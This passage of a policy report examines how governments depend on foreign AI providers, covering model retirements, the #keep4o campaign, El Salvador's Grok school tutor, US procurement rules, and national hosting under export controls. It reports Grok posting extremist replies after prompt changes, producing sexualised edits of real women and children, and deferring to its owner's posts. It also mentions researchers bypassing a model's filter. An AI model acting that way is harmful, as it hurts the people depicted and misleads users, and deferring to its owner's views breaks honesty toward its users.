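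Smaller changes are harder to establish because models give varying answers to the same question. In an earlier study that Kaplan cites, unchanged versions of two OpenAI models gave inconsistent answers 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time. Kaplan proposes testing the same model twice before looking for any change. The difference between those two runs shows how much variation is normal, and only a larger difference later counts as evidence of a change.

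Kaplan also found that a change to a model can escape notice when the model reasons before answering. When he trained a small model on harmful medical advice, its answers hardly changed as long as it reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice in its training data grew. Customers often switch reasoning off to save money, so a ministry should test the setting its citizens get.

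Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, suggest that customers write down what a model must do, test each risky task separately, and refuse any update that fails. In their small trial, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but with so few runs it could easily be the variation Kaplan describes. Better documented cases include three faults that Anthropic disclosed in its own systems in 2025, one of which had misdirected up to 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

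A country can refuse an update when the provider offers a new version and keeps the old one running for a while. If the provider changes the model without changing its name, the country has no old version to stay on, and by the time a test fails, citizens are already getting the new answers.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Ordinary users get less warning than developers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, then brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers after they complained. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and preferred the older model's style. It announced the final removal on 29 January 2026 and removed the model on 13 February.

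For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. About 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29 per cent users' rights and 28 per cent the lack of an equal replacement. Some users lost a tool they used for work. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user who had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow.

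People who post under a campaign's hashtag are not typical users. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o every day.

The service also changed while the model remained available. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked.

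Kirgis and colleagues found three times as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o as from GPT-5 in the ordinary ChatGPT interface, which was a good argument for retiring GPT-4o. A right to keep an old model would also keep its faults in use, and the users most attached to the model might be the ones it harms.

The campaign still won six more months for paying subscribers, who could threaten to cancel. If a ministry's provider retires the model behind a government assistant, the assistant's users have no subscription to cancel and may not know which company to complain to.

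### Why providers retire models

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity, since the chips that run an old model can't run a new one at the same time. Google gave a similar reason for restricting Gemini 2.5. OpenAI's *Deprecations* mentions reliability, declining use and making it easier for developers to choose a model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT to concentrate on the models most people use.

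Security is a stronger reason to move quickly. If someone finds a way to make a model help with an attack, the provider may block it with a filter, but a flaw in the weights can require a new model. A long guaranteed notice period would then keep the flawed model in service. This is presumably why both OpenAI and Microsoft keep an exception for emergencies.

The capacity to keep running a retired model is partly a matter of price. OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they can buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again some day. A customer with enough money may therefore be able to keep a retired model running, but a small country's benefits office probably can't outbid a bank for the capacity.

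### The missing evidence on public services

All these studies concern developers, consumers or researchers. None follows a public service through a model retirement, so their results may not apply to one. A ministry has more people to watch for announcements than most GitHub projects, but it also needs more approvals before it can switch models.

Albania's Diella and Ukraine's Diia.AI would be obvious cases to study. Both are assistants for government services that started on American models, Diella on OpenAI's through Microsoft and Diia.AI on Google's Gemini. A useful account of either would need to record the exact model version, when the government learned of its retirement, when it switched, the results of the same tests before and after the switch, and whether anyone told the public.

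Britain has published an official record for GOV.UK Chat that names the model version, so an outsider can look up when that version stopped working. But the record dates from October 2025, a year before the shutdown, so it can't show how the team chose a replacement or whether the chatbot's answers about Universal Credit changed.

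## Changes to a model's values: Grok and El Salvador's schools

A provider can keep a model in service and still change the views it expresses and the requests it refuses. Such changes are unusually well documented for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Twice in 2025, Grok posted extremist material after a change to its instructions, and in early 2026 it edited photographs to undress women when users asked. Between those episodes, El Salvador's government agreed to bring Grok into all its public schools.

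### What El Salvador and xAI agreed

On 11 December 2025, xAI (2025) announced that it would deploy Grok as a tutor in more than 5,000 Salvadoran public schools over two years, for more than a million pupils. Grok would follow the curriculum and adjust to each child's pace. The company and the government would develop the tutor together, and expected to produce datasets and methods for classrooms elsewhere. President Nayib Bukele called his country "a testbed for innovation". Dinero published a longer Spanish text, which also included a promise of frameworks for governance, audit and safety, and described Grok as a system that puts objectivity and truthfulness first.

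Bukele has bet on new technology before. In 2021, El Salvador became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender, according to the Associated Press' *El Salvador teams up with Elon Musk's xAI to bring AI* (2025). Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) quotes one of his officials calling the country "the World's AI Sandbox". But other governments are making similar deals. Singer (2026) mentions Microsoft's plan to supply more than 200,000 students and educators in the United Arab Emirates, and an OpenAI agreement covering 165,000 educators in Kazakhstan.

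Neither announcement gives a price, a notice period for changes to the model, or a rule on who keeps the pupils' conversations. Jen Kha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in xAI, said in an interview that El Salvador had put Grok in its schools for free (Martínez, 2026, *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas*). If she is right, the ministry saves money but can't withhold payment when it dislikes an update.

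### What had reached classrooms by late 2026

The government's AI tutoring programme is older than its deal with xAI. It began with ten schools in 2024, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026), and then grew into a pilot in 171. By September 2026 it had reached more than 1,000 schools, and Bukele promised to cover the rest within 18 months, by around March 2028. That is a few months after xAI's two years end.

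It is unclear how much of this is Grok. *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (El Salvador in English, 2026) names Grok and two education companies, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, as suppliers of the AI tools. In August Musk wrote that Grok was "providing schooling in El Salvador", but nobody seems to have published how many schools use it, for which subjects, or which version they use.

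In June 2026, 1,198 pupils from the pilot schools, an average of seven per school, took PISA for Schools, an international test of reading, mathematics and science. Bukele announced that their scores were about the same as the German and Swedish averages from 2022. He also said that the schools were not a representative sample, according to *Bukele aclara alcance de resultados del plan piloto educativo* (Carranza, 2026). The government had picked schools with basic infrastructure, internet access and communities willing to take part. It also trained teachers and improved connections, so he did not credit the tutors alone.

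The scores are even weaker evidence about Grok. *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (Minero, 2026) reported that the pilot had run for a little over a year. It must therefore have started months before the xAI agreement. A reading test also doesn't measure what a tutor said about politics.

The World Bank (2026) is lending El Salvador $501 million for the wider school reform, and the payments depend on progress in learning, effective use of technology and stronger institutions. Its press release does not mention xAI. The Bank has more leverage than most outsiders, but a ministry could meet targets for test scores and working devices even if the tutor's account of history changed completely.

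### Who can change the tutor's answers

xAI controls Grok's weights and its hard rules. The ministry controls the curriculum. Between them is the tutor's system prompt, and neither partner has said publicly who writes it. It could be the ministry, xAI or one of the education companies. Whoever does could tell the tutor to avoid a subject, or to present one view of it, without touching the model.

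Salvadoran law gives the national AI agency, ANIA, little power to inspect AI models. ANIA's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la inteligencia artificial y tecnologías* (2025) forbids the agency to demand a model's weights, source code or raw training data, or to force an outside audit of them. It may request only information such as a general description of the system, performance figures and statements of compliance. The rules have been in force since 2 September 2025, according to PwC's *Disposiciones sobre implementacion de IA*.

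Even those powers cover only systems that must be registered. Companies that only supply a general-purpose model to others are exempt. In education, a system must be registered if it plays the controlling part in decisions on admission, large-scale grading, pupils' progression or professional licensing. The operator, presumably the ministry here, must register it. Registered systems also need an impact assessment that includes tests for bias. A tutor that teaches pupils about the civil war but doesn't grade their essays probably needs neither registration nor an impact assessment.

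These rules bind the agency, not the ministry. The ministry could still have negotiated an audit by contract. The promised audit framework may provide for one, but the government has not published the framework.

### How a provider changes a model's values

Developers first train a model to continue text from books and the internet. They then give it examples of good answers, or have people and other models compare pairs of answers, and adjust its weights to make the preferred kind more likely. The people who choose between answers thus shape the model's politics. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI's guidance for its human raters warned them about "woke ideology". Such training can be cheap. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado spent less than $300 on computing to turn an OpenAI model into what he called RightWingGPT.

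A system prompt is quicker still, since an employee can change a sentence in minutes. A new filter leaves the weights alone too.

Musk has shown how quickly a provider can change a single answer. In July 2025 a user asked Grok about the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and its answer was misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. After an update the next day, Grok's answer was low fertility.

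Training and testing a separate model for each country would cost far more, so a provider normally runs identical copies of one model for everybody, and nobody in San Salvador or Jakarta has to install such a change. How far the change spreads depends on where the provider makes it. If xAI rewrites the prompt for Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, users of X see the result everywhere, but a school tutor with its own prompt may not change. If xAI retrains the weights, the tutor changes too once it moves to the new version. A slight shift in training may be a greater risk to El Salvador's pupils than the scandals on X, and it is also harder to notice.

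### Three failures of Grok

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering questions on X about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, a discredited claim that Musk had helped to spread. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the account's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, California time, instructing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company never named the employee responsible. The replies stopped the same day. xAI promised 24-hour monitoring and a review of every prompt change, and began to publish Grok's prompts.

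In July Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI, an update on the evening of 7 July had restored old instructions, including one that said Grok was not afraid to offend politically correct people. Another said to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it copied extremists. The update was active for 16 hours before xAI switched off the account's replies. The company said the underlying model was not to blame, which is plausible, though its training had evidently not made it resist such instructions.

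Outsiders had already noticed a different sentence in the published prompt, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. xAI removed that sentence too. Publishing the prompt helped people ask the right questions but did not give them the whole explanation.

The third failure lasted much longer. At the end of December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to edit pictures of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok posted the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying customers. On 14 January, about two weeks after the complaints became widespread, X announced that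 it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters were still able to get some such images from Grok after the announcement.

xAI published no technical explanation comparable to the one from July. Musk said that Grok only makes images that users request and that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts sometimes produces surprises. This hardly fits a case in which ordinary users typed ordinary requests in public. A missing or weak filter is a better explanation, and a company can choose how strict its filters are.

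### What governments did

No government seems to have taken formal action over the South Africa replies, which ended before most officials could have read about them. Turkey acted quickly in July, after Grok replied to users with insults about President Erdoğan, the country's founder Atatürk and religious values. On 9 July an Ankara court ordered about 50 of the posts blocked, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Poland's digital affairs minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission after Grok insulted Polish politicians. The Pentagon announced a contract with xAI one week after the offending update (Fortune, 2025).

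Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so a day later. Malaysia's regulator complained that X had relied mainly on users to report abuse. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X introduced new safeguards. Indonesia restored it on 1 February, on condition that the company kept its promises. Britain and the European Union opened investigations but did not block Grok.

The blocks probably helped, although X was also under pressure from British, European and Californian authorities that week. X also said it would stop users from making such images of real people wherever this was illegal. The company can therefore set different limits for different countries when it wants to, so it is technically possible for a government to have its own rules for a model.

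Governments used this power to protect very different people. Indonesia's block protected women who had not agreed to appear in the pictures, while Turkey's protected, among others, the country's president, whom it is a crime to insult there. Ordinary users did not make the decision in either country.

Blocking Grok would disrupt El Salvador much more than it did Indonesia. Indonesians who lost Grok for three weeks could use another chatbot, but a Salvadoran school that had built its lessons around the tutor would have to teach without it. Bukele's government signed its agreement five months after the MechaHitler posts, and there is no sign that the images changed its plans.

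### Measuring a shift in values

Scandals are easy to see, but finding smaller shifts takes repeat tests like Facchini's.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 twice with about 1,500 questions from American opinion polls. In March 2023 the model gave an opinion on 97.6 per cent of them. In June it gave an opinion on only 22.1 per cent and declined the rest. This change also reflects a choice of values by OpenAI, although it mainly made the model more reluctant to answer rather than moving it to the left or right.

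The New York Times used 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, to see which way updates had moved Grok's answers. By 11 July 2025, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. The updates only partly achieved Musk's aim of making Grok less progressive, so even a model's owner doesn't fully control how its answers change.

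A model's political judgments can also depend on the language it is used in. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues had more than a dozen models describe thousands of political figures from recent history, in English and in Chinese, and then rate how favourable each description was. The same model often judged the same person differently in the two languages. A ministry that tested its tutor only in English could therefore miss political leanings in what its pupils read in Spanish. Western and non-Western models also disagreed about people involved in international conflicts, which is one reason to expect political leanings in the Chinese models that anyone can download.

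Kaplan also mentions Naser (2026), which traced moral values through successive versions of 14 models. In Kaplan's own first trial of harmful training, the average score across seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same, although two of them had clearly changed. An AI tutor could likewise keep a steady score for political balance while its account of one massacre got worse.

Many of these tests make a model choose from fixed options, but *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) showed that models often express different views when they can write freely. A questionnaire can therefore show that something has changed, but it is a poor guide to what pupils will read, because they ask open questions.

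### Do users change their minds?

Experiments with adults suggest that changing a model's answers can change its users' beliefs. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set to favour one side. Those people argued for that side more often, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions leaned the same way.

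In another experiment, Potter and colleagues (2024) had 935 American voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with a language model. Biden's lead among them grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone.

Both studies measured opinions soon after a short session, and the effect may fade. A school tutor's influence could be stronger, because children use it for years and their teachers endorse it, or weaker, because children also hear about the war from their grandparents. No study appears to have compared what Salvadoran pupils believe before and after they get an AI tutor, so any claim that Grok has changed their politics would be a guess.

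### Washington's order on neutral models

Governments can also try to change a model's values directly. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes historical accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it is meant to exclude. It cites as a problem a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures, a failure that Google had admitted in 2024.

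The budget office's guidance came out on 11 December 2025, the day El Salvador announced its agreement. It tells agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. Under the order, suppliers can show compliance by disclosing documents such as system prompts and test results, and agencies should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. An American agency may see a model's system prompt, which isn't on ANIA's list of permitted requests.

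The order covers only federal purchases, which bring in very little money directly. According to Fortune (2025), xAI sold Grok to agencies for 42 cents under an 18-month deal, and OpenAI and Anthropic charged a dollar. But a provider that wants larger contracts later has a reason to please the government, and one model for everyone may be cheaper than a separate federal version. The order could then change the answers a pupil in Santa Ana gets, although Salvadorans had no say in it.

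There is no good evidence yet that this has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025, and OpenAI reported about 30 per cent less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. Given the timing, the order may have influenced this work, but Anthropic said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, and both companies had American customers who wanted even-handed models. A proper test would put the same questions, in several languages, to fixed model versions from before and after the order, and compare suppliers that sell to the US government with some that don't.

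Neutrality on American politics also doesn't guarantee neutrality on Salvadoran politics. Anthropic's test paired requests from opposite sides of mainly American disputes, and Grok 4 scored 96 per cent for even-handedness, slightly above Anthropic's own models. That is a good result on American politics, but it doesn't show how Grok handles a war in Central America.

### Whose account of the civil war?

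Suppose a fourteen-year-old in Morazán, in eastern El Salvador, asks the tutor who committed the atrocities of the civil war and whether the 1992 peace accords were worth anything. The war killed about 75,000 people. In December 1981 a US-trained army battalion murdered almost a thousand villagers, many of them small children, in and around El Mozote, also in Morazán. A United Nations truth commission attributed about 85 per cent of reported abuses to the state and its allies, and about 5 per cent to the guerrillas. In 2020 Bukele went to El Mozote and called both the war and the accords a farce. Two years later the legislature, which his party controls, replaced the anniversary of the accords with a day for the victims.

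One advantage of leaving the answer to xAI is that a Salvadoran official can't rewrite Grok's weights to protect the army. But xAI's idea of the truth isn't independent of its owner, Musk. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, sometimes searched for Musk's posts first. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for those of the company or Musk. xAI changed the prompt, but apparently nobody had planned the behaviour. The United States, xAI's home state, also has an interest in this lesson because it paid for much of the Salvadoran army's war.

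The government has a stronger claim to decide what Grok teaches in its schools than its critics may admit. Education ministries set the history curriculum in most countries. Bukele also won about 85 per cent of the vote in 2024, while Musk has no electoral mandate in El Salvador. Musk has said that Grok's operating principle is to "obey the laws of any given country or state", so xAI might well accept instructions from the ministry.

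However, a tutor is harder to scrutinize than a textbook, which is the same for every child and can be read by parents, historians and opposition politicians. An instruction to call the accords a farce could shape thousands of private conversations before anyone outside the ministry knew about it, and the tutor would answer each child who objected.

Salvadorans disagree about the war, so it would be hard for the tutor to follow public opinion instead, even if that sounds fairer. If it adopted the majority's view, it could override how the families of those killed at El Mozote understand their relatives' deaths. If it averaged everyone's view, it might produce a vague, false paragraph about violence on all sides.

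The tutor should treat the two halves of the pupil's question differently. Who killed the villagers is a matter of evidence, so it should say that the army did, whatever xAI, the president or poll respondents would prefer. Whether the accords were worth having is a judgement. The tutor should explain why Bukele calls them a farce and why many Salvadorans who fought, negotiated or lost relatives think they ended a war and made elections possible, and then let the pupil argue.

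This is itself a set of values, and somebody still has to decide which questions are settled and which opinions deserve a hearing. A government could call the army's guilt "disputed", and a provider could call its own politics "evidence". But a child who has heard several views can still reject the tutor's framing, which a child who has heard only one may not know to question.

The ministry should keep control of when and how long children study the war. It should also publish the tutor's instructions and a fixed set of history questions in Spanish, written with help from teachers, historians and survivors. Teachers could ask the tutor the same questions after every update and print the answers side by side, which ANIA's rules don't forbid. They have reason to want a role, since Bases Magisteriales, a teachers' group, complained in October that technology alone isn't solving education's problems,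 according to Diario Co Latino's *Bases Magisteriales* (2026).

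## Hosting foreign models on national soil

People use "national hosting" for arrangements that give a government different degrees of control. If El Salvador's schools ran Grok on machines in San Salvador, the education ministry might be able to refuse an update until teachers had tested it, or the machines might belong to an American company that installed updates when it chose. To tell such arrangements apart, a government has to ask who owns the hardware, who holds the weights and the keys that decrypt them, who installs updates, and which countries' courts can give orders to each party.

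### Three ways to bring a model inside the border

The simplest arrangement is an American company's own data centre in the customer's region. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), describes the extra controls that cloud companies sell with it. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and withdraw them, which makes the stored data unreadable to Microsoft. Those keys protect the customer's files but give no control over the model. The model has to work on readable text, so a citizen's question is exposed while the model answers it, unless the chips keep their memory encrypted too.

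Amazon has built a European cloud that is physically separate from its global network and run only by EU residents. But Amazon still owns it, through German subsidiaries.

In the second arrangement, a local company owns and operates the cloud but runs American software on it. In September 2025, the German software company SAP, OpenAI and Microsoft announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for employees of German governments, administrations and research institutions (SAP, 2025). It runs on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's Azure technology, and SAP promised to add more AI chips, according to TechRadar's *Germany is getting its own sovereign version of OpenAI*. The partners planned to launch the service in 2026, but it is unclear whether officials are using it yet.

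The partners don't seem to have said where the model's weights will be stored. If OpenAI puts an encrypted copy on Delos's servers, Delos can run the model without being able to copy it. If Delos only forwards requests to OpenAI or Microsoft, the German company controls little more than how requests reach the model.

More is publicly known about two French clouds of this type. Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu, which uses Microsoft's software, and the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records sworn testimony from company representatives at a parliamentary hearing in May 2026. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, said that Microsoft has no stake in Bleu or operational control over it, and that Bleu's services are physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. A Google executive said his company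 has only an observer's seat at S3NS, without a vote or a veto. Local staff can presumably decide when to install an update, but they depend on Microsoft or Google to write it.

In the third arrangement, a disconnected installation, the provider delivers its software, including a closed model's weights, to a site that has no link to the provider's network and sometimes none to the internet. Vetted local staff run the software. Google told the French hearing that it already sells such systems with AI included, and that they are popular in defence and finance.

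Anthropic said in evidence in its Pentagon case that it could not read, alter or switch off a copy of Claude that it had handed over, which suggests that disconnection can work well. But a provider that worries about theft may encrypt the weights and keep the key, or require the customer to renew a licence every few months. The installation would then still stop working after a cut-off, only later. Meinhardt and colleagues also report doubts about how isolated some of these systems are, and outsiders can't check many of them because they are secret.

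Stargate UAE, probably the largest partnership of this kind, doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. Stargate is OpenAI's data centre programme, and the United Arab Emirates was its first major foreign partner. Under the plan announced in 2025, the Abu Dhabi company G42 builds the site, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle operate it. The partners don't seem to have said publicly who will hold the keys or approve updates.

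| | US provider's regional data centre | Local operator with US software | Disconnected installation | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the hardware | US company | Local company | Usually the customer or a contractor | Probably G42 and its partners |
| Who holds the weights and keys | Provider or its cloud partner | Undisclosed for OpenAI for Germany | Customer has a copy; provider may keep the key | Probably OpenAI |
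| Who installs updates | US company | Local staff, once the US company supplies them | Local staff, from delivered files | Probably OpenAI and Oracle |
| Whom US courts can compel | The company running it | The US suppliers, and perhaps the operator | The provider, which has no access | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Whom local courts can compel | The local subsidiary | The operator | The operator | G42 and anyone working at the site |

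### What Microsoft could not guarantee the French Senate

The US CLOUD Act of March 2018 lets American authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction, even if the companies store it abroad. The authorities can get the content of files or messages only if a judge finds probable cause that it contains evidence of a specific serious crime, as de Bilbao explained at the May 2026 hearing.

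On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*, the inquiry asked him to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's explicit agreement, and he said he could not. *Not sovereign*, from heise online, reports that the question concerned data Microsoft receives through the purchasing body for schools and town halls.

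Carniaux added that such a transfer had never happened. Microsoft could refuse only formally unfounded requests, and it needed American permission to tell the customer about a request. "If we are compelled, we provide the data," the company's representatives said, according to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*.

De Bilbao told the later hearing that Microsoft had never given a French public-sector customer's data to any foreign authority, which is consistent with his evidence. American police probably aren't reading French town halls' files in bulk, but France cannot rule out a targeted order and might not hear about one.

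Local ownership helps. An American court can order Microsoft to hand over data it holds, but Microsoft holds little if Bleu keeps the data on separate machines. Meinhardt and colleagues think Amazon's European cloud gives weaker protection because an American company still owns it. They also note that Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any order to suspend their services in Europe, which suggests that keeping servers there does not put the companies beyond the reach of American law.

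French senators examined a bill on the use of foreign cloud companies. A Senate report calls those companies a risk to data sovereignty, but the committee narrowed the bill, partly because some local authorities would have struggled with the cost and the technical work.

The CLOUD Act only concerns access to data, so a country that is protected from it can still lose the use of a foreign model. The US government used export controls, a separate power, to cut off access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

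### Did the June order catch copies already abroad?

The letter to Anthropic required a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Re-export and in-country transfer apply to items that have already left the United States. Re-export mainly means sending an item from one foreign country to another (Bureau of Industry and Security, *§ 734.14 Reexport*). An in-country transfer is a change in an item's user or purpose within one foreign country (Bureau of Industry and Security, *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, 2016).

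Suppose a hospital group in Lyon had already been running its own copy of Fable 5 when the letter arrived. Under these definitions:

- It could probably have kept using the copy for the same work, since nothing would have moved or changed hands.
- Letting a second hospital group use the copy, or turning it from summarising records to hunting for software flaws, would have counted as an in-country transfer.
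- Sending a backup to Belgium would have been a re-export. So, probably, would giving the weights to a Moroccan engineer in Lyon.
- A new version of the weights sent from California would have been an ordinary export.

Similarly, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008) says that a company must halt a shipment already in transit when it learns that the shipment needs a licence. The rule covers unfinished transactions, not items that a customer has received and put to use.

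On the most natural reading, the letter would have frozen the Lyon copy without recalling it. But Mayer Brown points out that Commerce also treated remote use of a model as a controlled release. If every answer to a foreigner is a release, there would have been a new release each time a doctor typed a question into the hospital's copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against this reading, because Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release. According to the essay, handing over weights probably does.

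The matter was still unsettled when Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. The partial exemption of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), repeated the same three terms without explanation. No foreign customer is known to have held its own copy of either model.

A country that persuades a provider to ship a model's weights for local hosting gives the US government a stronger legal basis for blocking the delivery. Export control law covers weights more clearly than remote access, as Rozenshtein noted of the June order. The country gains independence only after the weights arrive, and it needs permission again for each new version.

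### What each arrangement would have done in June 2026

Anthropic had both a legal duty to stop serving foreigners and the technical ability to do so. Each hosting arrangement would have changed that duty and ability differently.

Using a regional data centre would not have preserved access, because the shutdown also covered the cloud platforms.

If OpenAI had received the same letter about a model at Stargate UAE, it and Oracle would have faced US penalties for keeping the model running. The Emirati government could have seized the data center, but the weights might have been encrypted, with no engineers there who could decrypt them.

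With a German operator, the company required to cut off access might not have been the one able to do so. OpenAI would have had to stop supplying Delos, but Delos, which had received no letter, could perhaps have kept an installed copy running if it held the keys. It would still have needed Microsoft and OpenAI for later updates, and its parent company does a lot of business in the United States. Delos might also have stopped early to be safe, since a Dutch cloud company reportedly turned away the International Criminal Court before American sanctions covered the court itself.

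A disconnected installation would most likely have kept working, since Anthropic could not have reached it. It would also have kept the filter that Amazon's researchers had bypassed. Other customers got a better filter on 1 July, but the disconnected customer would have needed someone to deliver it and, until Commerce lifted the controls, a licence.

If the US government was right about the danger, it should worry about disconnected copies of the newest models, because nobody can recall them. That gives it a reason to block such copies, or to allow them only for close allies. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the main buyers of disconnected clouds work in national security, defence and critical infrastructure, so an office that answers questions about housing benefit is unlikely to get one soon.

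### The promise of six more months

Some Europeans take comfort from a claim that cloud services would run for at least six months after an American cut-off. *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the claim only to unspecified "recent statements". It also quotes the strategist Ansgar Baums, who suggested that such a buffer "might become part of a customer reinsurance package" and would leave time for diplomacy. Baums was describing something cloud companies could offer, and the article doesn't explain what would keep the servers running.

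The record so far is discouraging. Anthropic switched off its models within hours, and Microsoft suspended Nayara Energy within ten days of the EU's sanctions. The International Criminal Court got six months in October 2026, but only because the US government allowed a winding-down period.

Six months is more believable for a cloud like Bleu, whose local staff run it on separate machines. Software keeps working when updates stop, but it becomes less safe as hackers find flaws that nobody can repair, and some parts may fail when a licence or security certificate expires. For an assistant that takes its facts from official web pages, an ageing model would probably matter less than the unpatched software around it.

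An operator could test the claim by cutting its connection to the American supplier for a few weeks and recording what stopped working. No operator seems to have published such a test.

### Stanford's survey of sovereign products

Meinhardt and colleagues published their brief in July 2026, a month after the order. They surveyed the main "sovereign" products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and looked less systematically at smaller companies. They found benefits, as many of the products keep government records inside the country and some give local developers their first access to advanced chips.

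But these products "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the companies that sell them. A country that builds everything on Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite much of its code to move to a rival such as AMD or Intel. OpenAI adapts its models to local languages but does not let customers inspect or modify the underlying system. Most large alternatives are also American, so a customer that changes supplier often still depends on the United States. A provider can also withdraw before anything is running, as OpenAI did when it shelved its Stargate project in Britain.

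The researchers worked from company announcements, technical blogs and news reports. They counted a project only if its backers explicitly presented it as a sovereignty initiative or, in Nvidia's case, called it an "AI factory". They found 25 countries with Nvidia AI factories and 18 OpenAI partnerships. These sources show what companies sell and who depends on whose parts, but not how hard it would be to leave a supplier, which depends on private contracts. The evidence is thinnest for disconnected installations, which offer the most independence. The researchers did not map them because too little information is public.

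Stanford's AI institute has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the brief's writers consults for Google. These ties might have softened the brief's criticism, but they make it unlikely that the criticism came from hostility to the companies.

None of the five companies seems to have responded directly to the brief. CIO Dive reported the brief's findings alongside Nvidia's description of AI factories as locally owned and operated. Nvidia cites the French economy ministry, which processes millions of documents using Nvidia technology on infrastructure controlled in France.

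The companies had made a broader defence at the French hearing in May. De Bilbao argued that no state or company can master the whole AI supply chain, so countries should focus on governing their dependencies. Google's representative agreed that everyone, including Google, has dependencies, and said the real problem was contracts that lock customers into one supplier. Google has less than 10 per cent of the French cloud market, so it would benefit if customers could leave its larger rivals more easily.

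This defence largely accepts Stanford's finding but disputes how much it matters. The companies have a point, because some dependencies are much worse than others. Losing a chip supplier, for example, is less urgent than losing a rented model. CNAS (2026) likewise says foreign partners have real control over how AI systems are configured and used, even though the underlying chips, frontier models and cloud technology remain American.

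### More control for whom?

Even the best of these arrangements gives control to a government or a company it trusts. A person who asks the model about a government benefit can't see the system prompt or delay an update, wherever the server is. National hosting could even leave that person worse off, because a ministry that runs the model itself can keep every question, match them to names and instruct the model to avoid certain subjects, and no foreign company would notice.

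In the Israeli surveillance case, Microsoft was able to disable some of the storage and AI services Unit 8200 used because they ran in Microsoft's own cloud. If Unit 8200 had used a disconnected installation, Microsoft could have withheld updates but could not have switched anything off.

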